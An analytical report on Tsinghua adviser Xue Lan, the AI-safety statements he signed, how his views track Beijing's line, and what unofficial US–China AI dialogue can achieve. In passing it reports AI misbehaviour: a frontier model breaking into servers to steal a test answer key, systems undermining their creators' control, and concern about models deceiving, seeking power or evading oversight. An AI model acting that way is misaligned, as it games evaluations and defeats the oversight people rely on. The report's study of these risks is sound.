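# Criticisms of Xue Lan's role and the limits of China's unofficial AI diplomacy

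## Who is Xue Lan, and what has he said about AI risk?

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He advises the Chinese government on artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 he has signed several international statements warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Foreign politicians and researchers invite him to explain what China is doing about those risks, but they disagree about how to interpret his answers.

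Xue trained in policy rather than computer science. According to *薛 澜*, Tsinghua University's profile of him as dean of Schwarzman College, he earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996. Between 2000 and 2018 he was deputy head and then head of Tsinghua's school of public policy. He also works on crisis management and global governance, and this shows in his comments on AI, which deal much more with who should test models and who should warn whom than with how the models work.

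### His posts

Two of Xue's posts tie him to the government. One is counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. The title carries some standing, since the premier hands new counsellors their certificates in person, as gov.cn's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020) reports he did for eleven others. But counsellors can only advise, and ministers are free to reject their advice.

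In January 2014, for example, Premier Li Keqiang called Xue and other scholars and entrepreneurs to the leadership compound in Beijing to comment on his draft Government Work Report, the annual statement of the government's plans. Xue could advise the premier directly but did not control the text. Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014) records that he suggested stronger social regulation and pay reform in fields such as education and medicine.

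He also chairs the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. As chair, he helps shape official guidance, such as the ethical norms the committee published in 2021, but the post does not let him make law or penalise companies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that he "was" the chair. The past tense probably refers to 2021, because Fudan University's profile *Xue Lan* (2026), dated 16 July, still lists him as the committee's director.

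Xue is dean of both the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and Schwarzman College at Tsinghua. I-AIIG sends the government recommendations on domestic AI rules, studies what other countries are doing and organises international conferences. Being its dean also gives him access to discussions abroad. Tsinghua University's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) describes a United Nations consultation where he spoke in that capacity. Schwarzman College runs a master's programme that draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China, so that post gives him many foreign contacts but no part in making policy. He currently holds both posts, and 21st Century Business Herald's *专访薛澜* (2026), an interview published on 20 November, introduces him by both titles.

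His fifth relevant post is at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, which lists him as a nonresident senior fellow of its John L. Thornton China Center. The position offers him a platform and contacts in the United States, but it doesn't by itself show that he takes part in Brookings's dialogue with Tsinghua on AI and national security. The Chinese partner in that dialogue is a separate body, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), under the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

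Tsinghua and Brookings both list the fellowship and the State Council counsellorship, but their pages are undated, so the evidence that he still holds these two positions is somewhat weaker than for the others.

None of Xue's five posts allows him to issue regulations. Singer and colleagues, who write for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, count him among China's "policy entrepreneurs", people who cannot decide policy themselves but promote ideas to those who can. They also call him an important external adviser to the State Council. Both descriptions seem right, but neither shows how often anyone acts on his advice.

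### The warnings he has signed

Most of the statements on extreme AI risk that Xue has signed come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. He joined at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* does not list him among the signatories from the first, near Oxford in October 2023.

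The Beijing statement is the most concrete of those he is known to have signed. Its signatories proposed "red lines" that would prohibit developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. They also set out measures to keep developers from crossing these lines.

Two months later Xue co-authored "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", an article in the journal *Science* whose first author was the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The article warned of large-scale misuse and of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The article proposed combining technical safety research with governance that adapts as the systems improve.

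In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a working report on AI safety as a global public good. Singer and colleagues identify Xue as the lead drafter. In economics, a public good benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. If AI safety is such a good, governments have a reason to share the work even while they compete over the technology.

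The phrase turned up again in September 2024, in the title of the statement from the third IDAIS meeting, in Venice, which Xue also signed. The Venice group asked for

- international agreements and institutions that could coordinate the response to an AI emergency,
- safety assurance frameworks, meaning a fuller set of guarantees from those who develop advanced systems,
- more money for safety research, and for methods of checking whether the safety claims of companies and states are true.

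Xue may have brought his idea from the Chinese report to Venice, though the phrase could equally have been in use already. He has stayed with something close to it. The headline of his November 2026 interview translates as "AI governance is a global public good".

Singer and colleagues found that Xue had signed two of the three IDAIS statements as of June 2025. He also signed the next one, in Shanghai in July 2025. (The label beside his name on the IDAIS page hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI mentions only Beijing and Venice, but the same page lists him as attending in Shanghai, and the full list includes him.) The subject in Shanghai was deception, and the signatories held that some existing AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations before release, monitoring before and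 after release, red lines that an international body could help to verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

A fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names two Tsinghua scientists as signatories, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, but does not mention Xue. He is therefore confirmed to have signed three of the five statements.

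The 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, goes further than anything else on this list. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Beijing red lines rule out particular abilities, while this statement would stop a whole line of development at companies in both countries. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, quotes it in full. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang among those who signed. Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who sits on the national AI governance expert committee, said in April 2026 that Xue had joined as well, but this second-hand account is weak evidence.

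Xue has also taken part in more technical work. SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025) lists him for the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, followed in May. Assessing the risk of loss of control is one of its many headings.

### What he writes under his own name

A joint statement is a compromise among dozens of people, so Xue's own articles better show what he emphasises. In October 2026 he published two in Chinese, both of which present the danger as current. *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* ("Building institutions for global AI governance") (Xue, 2026) opens with an incident in July 2026 in which a foreign frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, broke into an open-source platform's servers and took the answer key to a test.

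Xue argues more fully in the longer article, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI governance: the current state and the opportunities"; Xue, 2026). He writes that national safety institutes have divided along geopolitical lines. Each country tests frontier models by its own methods and does not recognise the others' results, so nobody can check one country's verdict on a model against another's. He adds that export controls and limits on exchange have disrupted joint research. In his view, the shortage of shared tools turns from an academic question into one of survival once models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find security holes on a large scale by themselves.

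His proposals are modest by comparison. He wants the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in July 2026, to set up its first working groups on keeping AI from helping anyone design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, protecting critical infrastructure from AI attacks, and preventing loss of control over AI. He also expects the United States and China to discuss a channel for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. He thinks such a channel would be technical enough to avoid politics and would still build a minimum of trust.

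Much of the article, however, is about development and American technology policy, which would surprise a reader who knew Xue only from the IDAIS statements. The safety working groups come last of its six recommendations, after sections on great-power coordination, help for poorer countries and cultural diversity. None of the six calls for prohibitions like those he signed on to in Beijing.

### Official and unofficial talks

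Diplomats distinguish official from unofficial dialogue, and Xue's international work is almost entirely unofficial. Official dialogue, known as Track I, consists of talks between governments, such as the US–China intergovernmental dialogue on AI of mid-September 2026, which Xue mentions in his article. Participants in these talks speak for their states and can commit them, within the limits of their instructions.

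Track II dialogues are talks between experts and former officials who do not formally represent their governments. One example is a US–China dialogue on the digital economy that held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes off-the-record discussions among former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. Participants can speak more freely than diplomats, but any text they agree on does not bind any government.

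IDAIS is closer to Track II than to Track I, though officials have had some involvement. A serving official of Singapore's media and communications authority signed the Venice statement. In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists met senior Chinese officials after their own discussions.

### Who the outside analysts are

Much of the English-language analysis of Xue and his circle comes from a few sources. Singer and colleagues wrote the fullest account of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that Xue, Yao, Fu and others helped build as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, argued in an August 2024 essay that China's views on AI safety were changing quickly. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reports in English on Chinese safety research and governance, notably in its newsletter *AI Safety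 in China*.

Advocates also cite Xue. MIRI, an American research institute, considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists his concern among the signs that China might cooperate.

Some of these observers have institutional ties to Xue. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement alongside him, and Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. People who take part in unofficial dialogue have some interest in believing that it works, which may influence how they assess it. That is no reason to dismiss their institutions' work, and Singer and colleagues are frank about CnAISDA's weaknesses.

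### What critics dispute

Critics raise three separate questions, and it is possible to be optimistic on one and pessimistic on the others.

Xue warns about loss of control over AI. He also appears as an expert guest in People's Daily's *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (2026), part of the party newspaper's series on studying Xi Jinping Thought. He may be stating his own convictions, passing on what the leadership wants foreigners to hear, or doing some of each.

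By IDAIS's own account, Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Officials can express enthusiasm without committing to act, so this is weak evidence that dialogue with Xue can change policy.

Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that CnAISDA had yet to turn its international engagement into substantive safety policy at home, particularly rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. They were judging the group, not Xue alone, and China has issued many AI rules since then.

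## Do his public views follow the Chinese government's line?

Xue talks to American and Chinese audiences about the same risks, so readers can compare what he tells each audience with what he tells the other and with what the Communist Party publishes. He agrees with the party on most things. The exceptions mostly concern extreme risk, which he discussed in more specific terms than the party did, well before its theory journal covered the subject in similar detail.

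### The Sanders panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol on whether AI threatens human existence. Xue and Zeng Yi, his colleague on the national AI governance expert committee, joined by video from China. Some accounts date the event to 30 April because it was already 7 a.m. that day in Beijing. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

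Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four panellists thought the best-known warnings about human extinction were not overstated. Xue's own remarks were less dramatic than that suggests. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, provides a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In it, Zeng answers the questions about extinction and about AI escaping human control, while Xue talks about institutions.

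Sanders asked him whether the world had come together over AI as it once had over nuclear weapons and pandemics. Xue replied that it had been trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He described the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, a United Nations (UN) scientific panel and various regional and bilateral efforts as fragmented. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that develops faster than the rules, and geopolitics, which makes it hard for the major AI countries to design safeguards together.

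Sanders also reminded him that he had once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". Xue answered that people should drop the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He said that many of the leading companies come from those two countries today, but a disruptive innovation could change that, so the real contest is a global one to build models that are both useful and safe. He wanted the two countries to look for "safe zones" where their interests coincide. One was safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He said scientists could work together on standards, technology and protocols. Another was helping poorer countries get access to AI.

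His institute posted its own version of these answers two weeks later. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) matches the transcript closely and keeps his admission that China's system for regulating AI still has "weaknesses and problems". On the panel, Xue called AI a change that we must learn to "cope with", but the institute's version has "embrace" instead. He may simply have departed from his notes, so we can't conclude much from the difference.

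Zeng said on this panel that Xue had signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. Xue was taking part and did not correct him in his transcribed remarks, so the claim is somewhat more believable than an ordinary second-hand report.

### What the critics said

Most of the criticism was aimed at Sanders. In a preview of the panel, Fox News wrote that he was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". It described Xue as a professor at a "CCP-funded" (Chinese Communist Party) university and the chairman of a ministry-backed committee. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the outlet that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but objected to partnering with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" to discuss them. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus AI, and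 complained that Sanders still wanted to give China "a seat at the table".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, according to the news site Domino Theory. His objection would rule out any foreign expert, so it has little to do with Xue. Bessent also did not object to discussing AI with China as such. Two weeks later, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, he counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's most important achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

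The *Washington Post* ran an editorial headed "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Pekingnology quotes the *Post*'s editors as writing that Xue and Zeng "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". This describes Xue's part in the discussion poorly, because in his transcribed remarks he mentions the UN only while listing efforts he considers ineffective.

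Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. He added, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that competition between the two countries does not rule out cooperation on safety. That is a fair answer to people who oppose any contact. But the comparison with Xi, who plainly speaks for China, does not help much with the worry that Xue's audience cannot tell whom he speaks for.

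### State ties and acting for Beijing

The critics conflate the claim that Xue has ties to the Chinese state with the claim that he was acting for Beijing. The first is true: his own university publicizes those ties, and Fox News reported his committee post correctly. A list of his positions cannot settle the second.

Showing that Xue was acting for Beijing would require more evidence, such as instructions from officials, a text they had approved, or a message for foreigners that he does not repeat at home. None of these critics produced instructions or an approved text. His statements at home are public, so anyone can compare them with what he tells foreigners.

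Domino Theory also reports a claim by Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Bessent, that China-linked actors are amplifying American opposition to data centres. Lyman relies heavily on Chinese state media coverage of energy prices and pollution. Samm Sacks, who studies US–China technology policy, thinks state media is probably exploiting arguments that Americans were already having. Even if Lyman is right, that coverage is not evidence about Xue, who did not discuss data centres in his transcribed remarks.

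### What he told *People's Daily*

At the end of July 2026 *People's Daily* published an interview with Xue, which Pekingnology translated. Much of what he said could have come from a government spokesman. He praised the "vision and foresight" of Xi's approach, said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI, and described the party as "particularly good at learning". He defended the new World AI Cooperation Organization and called the idea that China meant it to replace the UN in some areas "a complete misconception". He argued that the UN has the legitimacy and the power to bring countries together, and that the new body would help turn ideas into action. He declined to say much about the United States, except that there was "little reason to expect more from it".

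In the same interview, Xue sorted the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society. He called loss of control the most concerning and said that both it and misuse had begun to emerge. He also reported growing concern that frontier models "may already have entered a dangerous phase", and raised the idea of a pause himself, saying that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. He did not endorse a pause, and when the interviewer asked whether one could work, he did not answer directly. He spoke instead about AI repeatedly improving itself without any human engineers, a stage he said "must be avoided".

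Xue was more alarming about AI in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, than he was at the US Capitol. Circumstances explain some of the difference, since Sanders put the frightening questions to Zeng, and the newspaper interview came three months later. The difference is still evidence against the view that Chinese experts exaggerate extreme risk to foreigners, perhaps to persuade Americans to slow down. If Xue were doing that, he would probably have talked about a pause at the Capitol, and not just in *People's Daily*.

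His treatment of the United States changes with the audience. In Washington he presented geopolitics as a difficulty that both countries share. In his longer October article, written for Chinese readers, he accuses the technologically leading countries of using the language of governance to disguise a technology blockade, and the policies he lists show that he mainly means the United States. He also told the panel that newcomers could upset the American and Chinese lead, but told *People's Daily* that perhaps only those two countries have the resources to build frontier models. Each audience heard the statement that suited it, though the two are compatible, since one is about the future and the other about the present.

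The October article also shows how warnings about loss of control can support the government's narrative. Xue cites two American examples, Anthropic's Mythos model and a call by the company's chief executive for a pause, and then argues that China is filling a vacuum in safety governance. He names no Chinese model as a danger in the article or the *People's Daily* interview, and no Chinese policy as mistaken in either text or on the Sanders panel. A loyal adviser would behave this way, but so would an independent one who wanted to keep his access.

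### His positions beside the official ones

Sources for the "official position" differ in authority. Xi's speeches and formal party decisions carry the most weight, and articles in party and state media carry less, though their editors choose words carefully. The fullest recent example is Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. A few months earlier, *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("The world urgently needs to improve AI governance faster"), from the state news agency Xinhua, covered some of the same ground. On competition, Concordia AI quotes China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, who proposed before the May summit that the two countries hold a "race to the top" on safety.

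| Topic | What Xue said | Audience | Official position | Match or departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI "race" | The real race is global, for good and safe models | Sanders panel | The ambassador wants a "race to the top" on safety | Match |
| International efforts | Fragmented and not very effective | Sanders panel | Xinhua and Qing Yuan also call them fragmented | Match |
| American policy | Governance language disguises a technology blockade | Chinese readers, October | Qing Yuan condemns unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs | Match |
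| Loss of control | The most concerning risk | *People's Daily* | Xi calls for AI to be safe and controllable; Qing Yuan later warns of a threat to human survival | Match, though Xue was specific earlier |
| A pause | More people in the industry are asking about one | *People's Daily* | Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down | Mild departure |
| Where cooperation should start | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control | Chinese readers, October | Qing Yuan would start with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief | Departure |

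Some of the overlap between Xue's public views and the government's line is weak evidence that he is a mouthpiece. For example, he and Xinhua both complain that AI governance is fragmented, but so do many people outside China.

As the last row shows, Qing Yuan wants countries to begin with subjects of low political sensitivity and build trust before moving on to harder ones. Xue's proposed working groups would start with some of the most dangerous subjects, on the grounds that international agreement about them is already firmest. His article appeared five weeks before the *Qiushi* essay, and an essay in a party journal is not an order in any case. He was therefore not defying it, but his priorities do seem to be his own.

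### Who spoke first?

The party's statements on extreme AI risk mostly came later than Xue's and were vaguer, which suggests that he was not only repeating the party. He signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and the *Science* article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), followed on 20 May.

At the Third Plenum in July 2024, the party leadership set out its economic and social plans for the next five years. The plenum's decision included the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues call this the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then, and note that the goal appeared alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. But the decision did not specify which AI risks the system was for. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international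 relations", which are very different concerns from an irreversible loss of human control. A senior official from Jiangsu province came closer to that concern in a follow-up article in *People's Daily*, calling for research on frontier safety technology and on keeping large models controllable.

In April 2025, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and also risks and challenges never met before. Zhang Xin quotes the statement in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"). It is broad enough to cover almost any risk. Zhang's own list starts with biased algorithms and ends with loss of control over the technology.

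State media had meanwhile begun printing much starker warnings from academics. In a conversation on the state-run site Huanqiu, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a newspaper commentator asked Zeng about the October 2025 call to halt superintelligence. Zeng replied that the central dangers were losing control of such a system and failing to align its goals with human values. So Xue was not breaking a taboo when *People's Daily* interviewed him in July 2026. Earlier that month, Xi had also given a speech in Shanghai, and one of its four main points was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable.

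The *Qiushi* essay went further than any of the official texts before it. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

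The same post gives reasons for caution, because the Chinese term may mean a looser "intelligence burst" and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, not as a change of policy. The warning is also only one sentence in a long essay mostly about development, fragmented institutions and geopolitics. But the editors evidently stood by it, since *Qiushi*'s website republished the part containing it as a separate article on 27 November.

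Xue therefore signed specific warnings about loss of control more than two years before *Qiushi* printed one, but he was less far ahead of the government than that gap suggests. Singer and colleagues point out that at the British summit in November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. That was four months before Xue's first IDAIS statement. The demand that AI should always remain under human control, which he and Qing Yuan now both make, was already in his own committee's 2021 ethical norms, so on that point it makes little sense to ask whether the adviser or the government spoke first.

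### Why they agree

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that Xue conforms. Singer and colleagues explain that the system encourages this because university presidents in China are generally party officials, which keeps research and institutional priorities in line with national objectives. Tsinghua is also especially close to government decision-makers. Conformity would account for Xue's praise of Xi, his harsher treatment of the United States when addressing Chinese audiences and his silence about particular Chinese mistakes. It explains less well why he signed detailed warnings when the party's own language was still vague.

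Xue could also be influencing the government's line. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas who often advise senior leaders. In June 2025 they thought a recent speech by Xi suggested that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking. That tentative judgement was about the group as a whole, and other members had their own claims to influence. Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi, and Fu was already promoting the principle that AI should be safe and controllable in 2019. Even if the group did persuade Xi, outsiders can't tell how much Xue contributed.

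Xue and the government may also have reacted independently to the same events, which looks like the best explanation for 2026. Xinhua cited Mythos as a cause of alarm in July, and Xue did so in October. Concordia AI found that a May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, also cited Mythos and warned about loss of control. If everyone in Beijing was reading about the same model, Xue and officials could have reached similar views without officials instructing him or listening to him.

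These explanations can all be partly true. Singer and colleagues write that CnAISDA's experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risk, while the government probably backs the association mainly because it wants a part in international discussions. Such a government can give Xue a platform because his sincere views suit it, without telling him what to say, and withdraw the platform if he stops being useful. His warnings could then be honest without committing Beijing to anything.

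Concordia AI takes a similar view of Chinese experts in general. When it introduced a selection of them in May 2026, it wrote that their opinions "do not reflect official government policy, but they help shape the domestic debate". The selection did not include Xue, but it did include Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, who rejects the "AI race" narrative much as Xue does. Sheehan's comment was about the *Qiushi* essay, not about Xue. Neither Sheehan nor Concordia AI seems to have said publicly whether Xue speaks for Beijing, so applying their general views to him is an inference.

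## How independent is unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, and what can it achieve?

Most of Xue's work abroad is unofficial, so what he can achieve depends partly on what unofficial talks can achieve. The dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS is a useful example because it has run since 2019 and its leaders on both sides have publicly discussed its difficulties. Brookings does not mention Xue in its accounts of the dialogue.

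### How the Brookings–CISS dialogue works

Brookings and CISS each bring a team of experts on national security technology to a meeting in a third country. In early 2024, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, were funding the meetings. They call the venues neutral, though the ninth meeting was in Munich, and Germany is a US ally. They do not explain how the teams are chosen. Presumably each institution chooses its own, which would mean that CISS, part of a Chinese state university, decides which Chinese experts attend, even though private foundations pay for the meetings.

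Chinese participants in such talks include people from industry as well as academics. The podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026) has three guests with long experience of Track II dialogues. Two are from universities in Shanghai, and the third runs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute.

The teams meet quietly and publish little. David Edelman, an American participant, explained why in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast he recorded with Hass at a United Nations conference. He said participants can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability", which lets officials disown any idea that proves embarrassing.

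Ideas reach officials mainly through the participants' own contacts. Hass and Edelman have both worked in the US government, and by Edelman's account Hass more or less ran Xi Jinping's previous state visit to the United States. On the Chinese side, Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister before she led CISS. Edelman said officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies" and rely on outsiders for that work. His account is plausible, but neither he nor Hass described what the teams tell their governments after a meeting, or which officials listen.

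By early 2024, according to Hass and Kahl, the two teams agreed on three principles:

- Weapons that use AI should comply with international law, particularly the rules that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.
- These weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

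The teams are also compiling a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed its first six entries, which covered weapons systems in general, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons, lethality, autonomy and automation, and how people and machines interact. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to negotiate common ones. The comparison is useful because two countries that define "autonomous weapon" differently could sign the same promise about such weapons and take on different obligations.

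The agreed principles are general, and "appropriate" oversight could mean almost anything. They also concern military AI, whereas Xue's warnings are mostly about frontier models escaping control or helping people build weapons.

### What its leaders find difficult

Edelman said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other, and that the wider relationship affects it regardless of what the experts do. Hass called progress "very jagged", because some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and then the talks would suddenly become more productive. If he is right, one or two disappointing meetings are weak evidence of whether a dialogue works.

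Edelman's Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS. CISS's Chinese version of one of her articles also lists her as vice dean of I-AIIG, where Xue is dean. Her two positions make it easy for ideas to pass between the institutes, but they do not make Xue a member of the dialogue.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the English original of that article, calls the main obstacles political rather than technical. Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. Some worry that attending such meetings could make later travel harder for them or cause regulatory trouble for their employers, so Xiao recommends meeting virtually or in third countries. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap": companies and universities know the most about frontier AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national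 crisis.

She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before official talks. But the US Commerce Department moved to further limit China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The move did not stop the meeting, but restrictions of this kind may do more damage to exchanges between researchers, who have less political protection than presidents.

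### How free are the participants?

The most obvious objection to Track II dialogue with China is that the Chinese participants depend on the state, through the same university ties that make Xue's independence hard to judge. Edelman answered sceptics by saying that people outside government "are not the government". That argument works better for his own team than for Xiao's. A former American official can attack the president's China policy and keep a job at a think tank, while a Chinese professor who attacked Xi's policy would be taking a much greater risk.

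The Chinese participants have some room to criticize their government, however. Xiao wrote in her September article that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official talks, and so had left the United States to shape much of it. The criticism is mild, and a government could find it useful, but CISS published it on its own website.

Secrecy makes the question harder to settle. Hass and Kahl wrote that the talks had narrowed differences and "puncture[d] myths", but outsiders have no transcript to check this against. The usual defence of secrecy is that nobody would try out an unfinished idea in public, and that seems right. Secrecy also means that nearly all the evidence of success comes from people who run the dialogue. Outsiders can read the glossary, but it compares documents that were already public, so it reveals little about the private discussions.

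### What can they discuss safely?

Some American officials worry more about what their own side might give away than about whether Chinese participants are independent. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines this concern. Oliver Guest also co-wrote the Carnegie study with two others.

They distinguish two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, in which participants pass on knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. Safety research can cause this by accident. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model easier to steer and therefore safer, but also more useful, including to a rival's armed forces.

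The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, where participants reveal how advanced their country's AI is when their government wanted that kept secret. They might do so deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while describing where companies are investing. A rival could then attack a weakness or plan around a strength. It is less clear whether such disclosure would also speed up an AI race. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which disclosure makes racing more dangerous and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of finishing first.

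Their solution is to choose the agenda carefully. They think participants can compare national regulations, lessons from testing models before release, and ideas for red lines with little risk of either leak. Some technical subjects also make their list because they improve safety without adding much capability:

- detecting when an AI system is behaving abnormally,
- keeping systems safe when they interact with one another,
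- preventing systems from seeking excessive influence,
- testing for abilities that would help a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, to evade oversight.

This seems a good answer to the objection that any serious conversation must leak secrets. Guest and Williams deliberately left out espionage against people who travel to a meeting, and they do not try to decide how much leakage would be worth accepting for a given gain in safety.

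### No power to commit, and little help from Washington

Edelman sees an advantage in participants being unable to bind their governments, because governments can adopt the ideas they like and ignore the rest. He is right that people are more willing to explore ideas when they can't commit a government to them. But a red line that only professors have agreed on doesn't restrain any company or army. This is true of both the statements Xue has signed at IDAIS and the Brookings–CISS principles.

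There are obstacles on the American side too. The US Entity List includes a member of CnAISDA, the association Xue helped to build, and American companies generally need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to listed organisations. A listing does not forbid conversation, but it may lead a cautious company or university lawyer to decide that a meeting is not worth the trouble.

According to Guest and Williams, American policymakers also complain that the United States has to make concessions to China merely to get a dialogue. Some former officials reply that Washington benefits too, telling Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that official safety talks give it insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable answer for a US audience, though Beijing can presumably learn the same kinds of things about the United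 States.

### Is closeness to government a defect?

A Chinese participant's closeness to the government is a real defect for anyone seeking an independent opinion on whether a Chinese model is dangerous or whether Chinese rules work. But a foreigner who wants to know what Beijing might accept, or to get an idea to someone senior there, needs a person whom officials trust, and a completely independent Chinese scientist would be less useful for that.

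The Brookings–CISS dialogue seems designed for people who can carry messages between the two governments. Hass, Edelman and Fu are useful because of their government careers, and other participants are unlikely to mistake them for neutral observers. Problems arise when outside audiences treat such people as independent sources. Xue's advisory posts should make him fairly good at carrying messages, but they give American listeners less reason to take his word for how well Chinese safety policy works. They would need to check that in some other way.

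### What happened in the official talks

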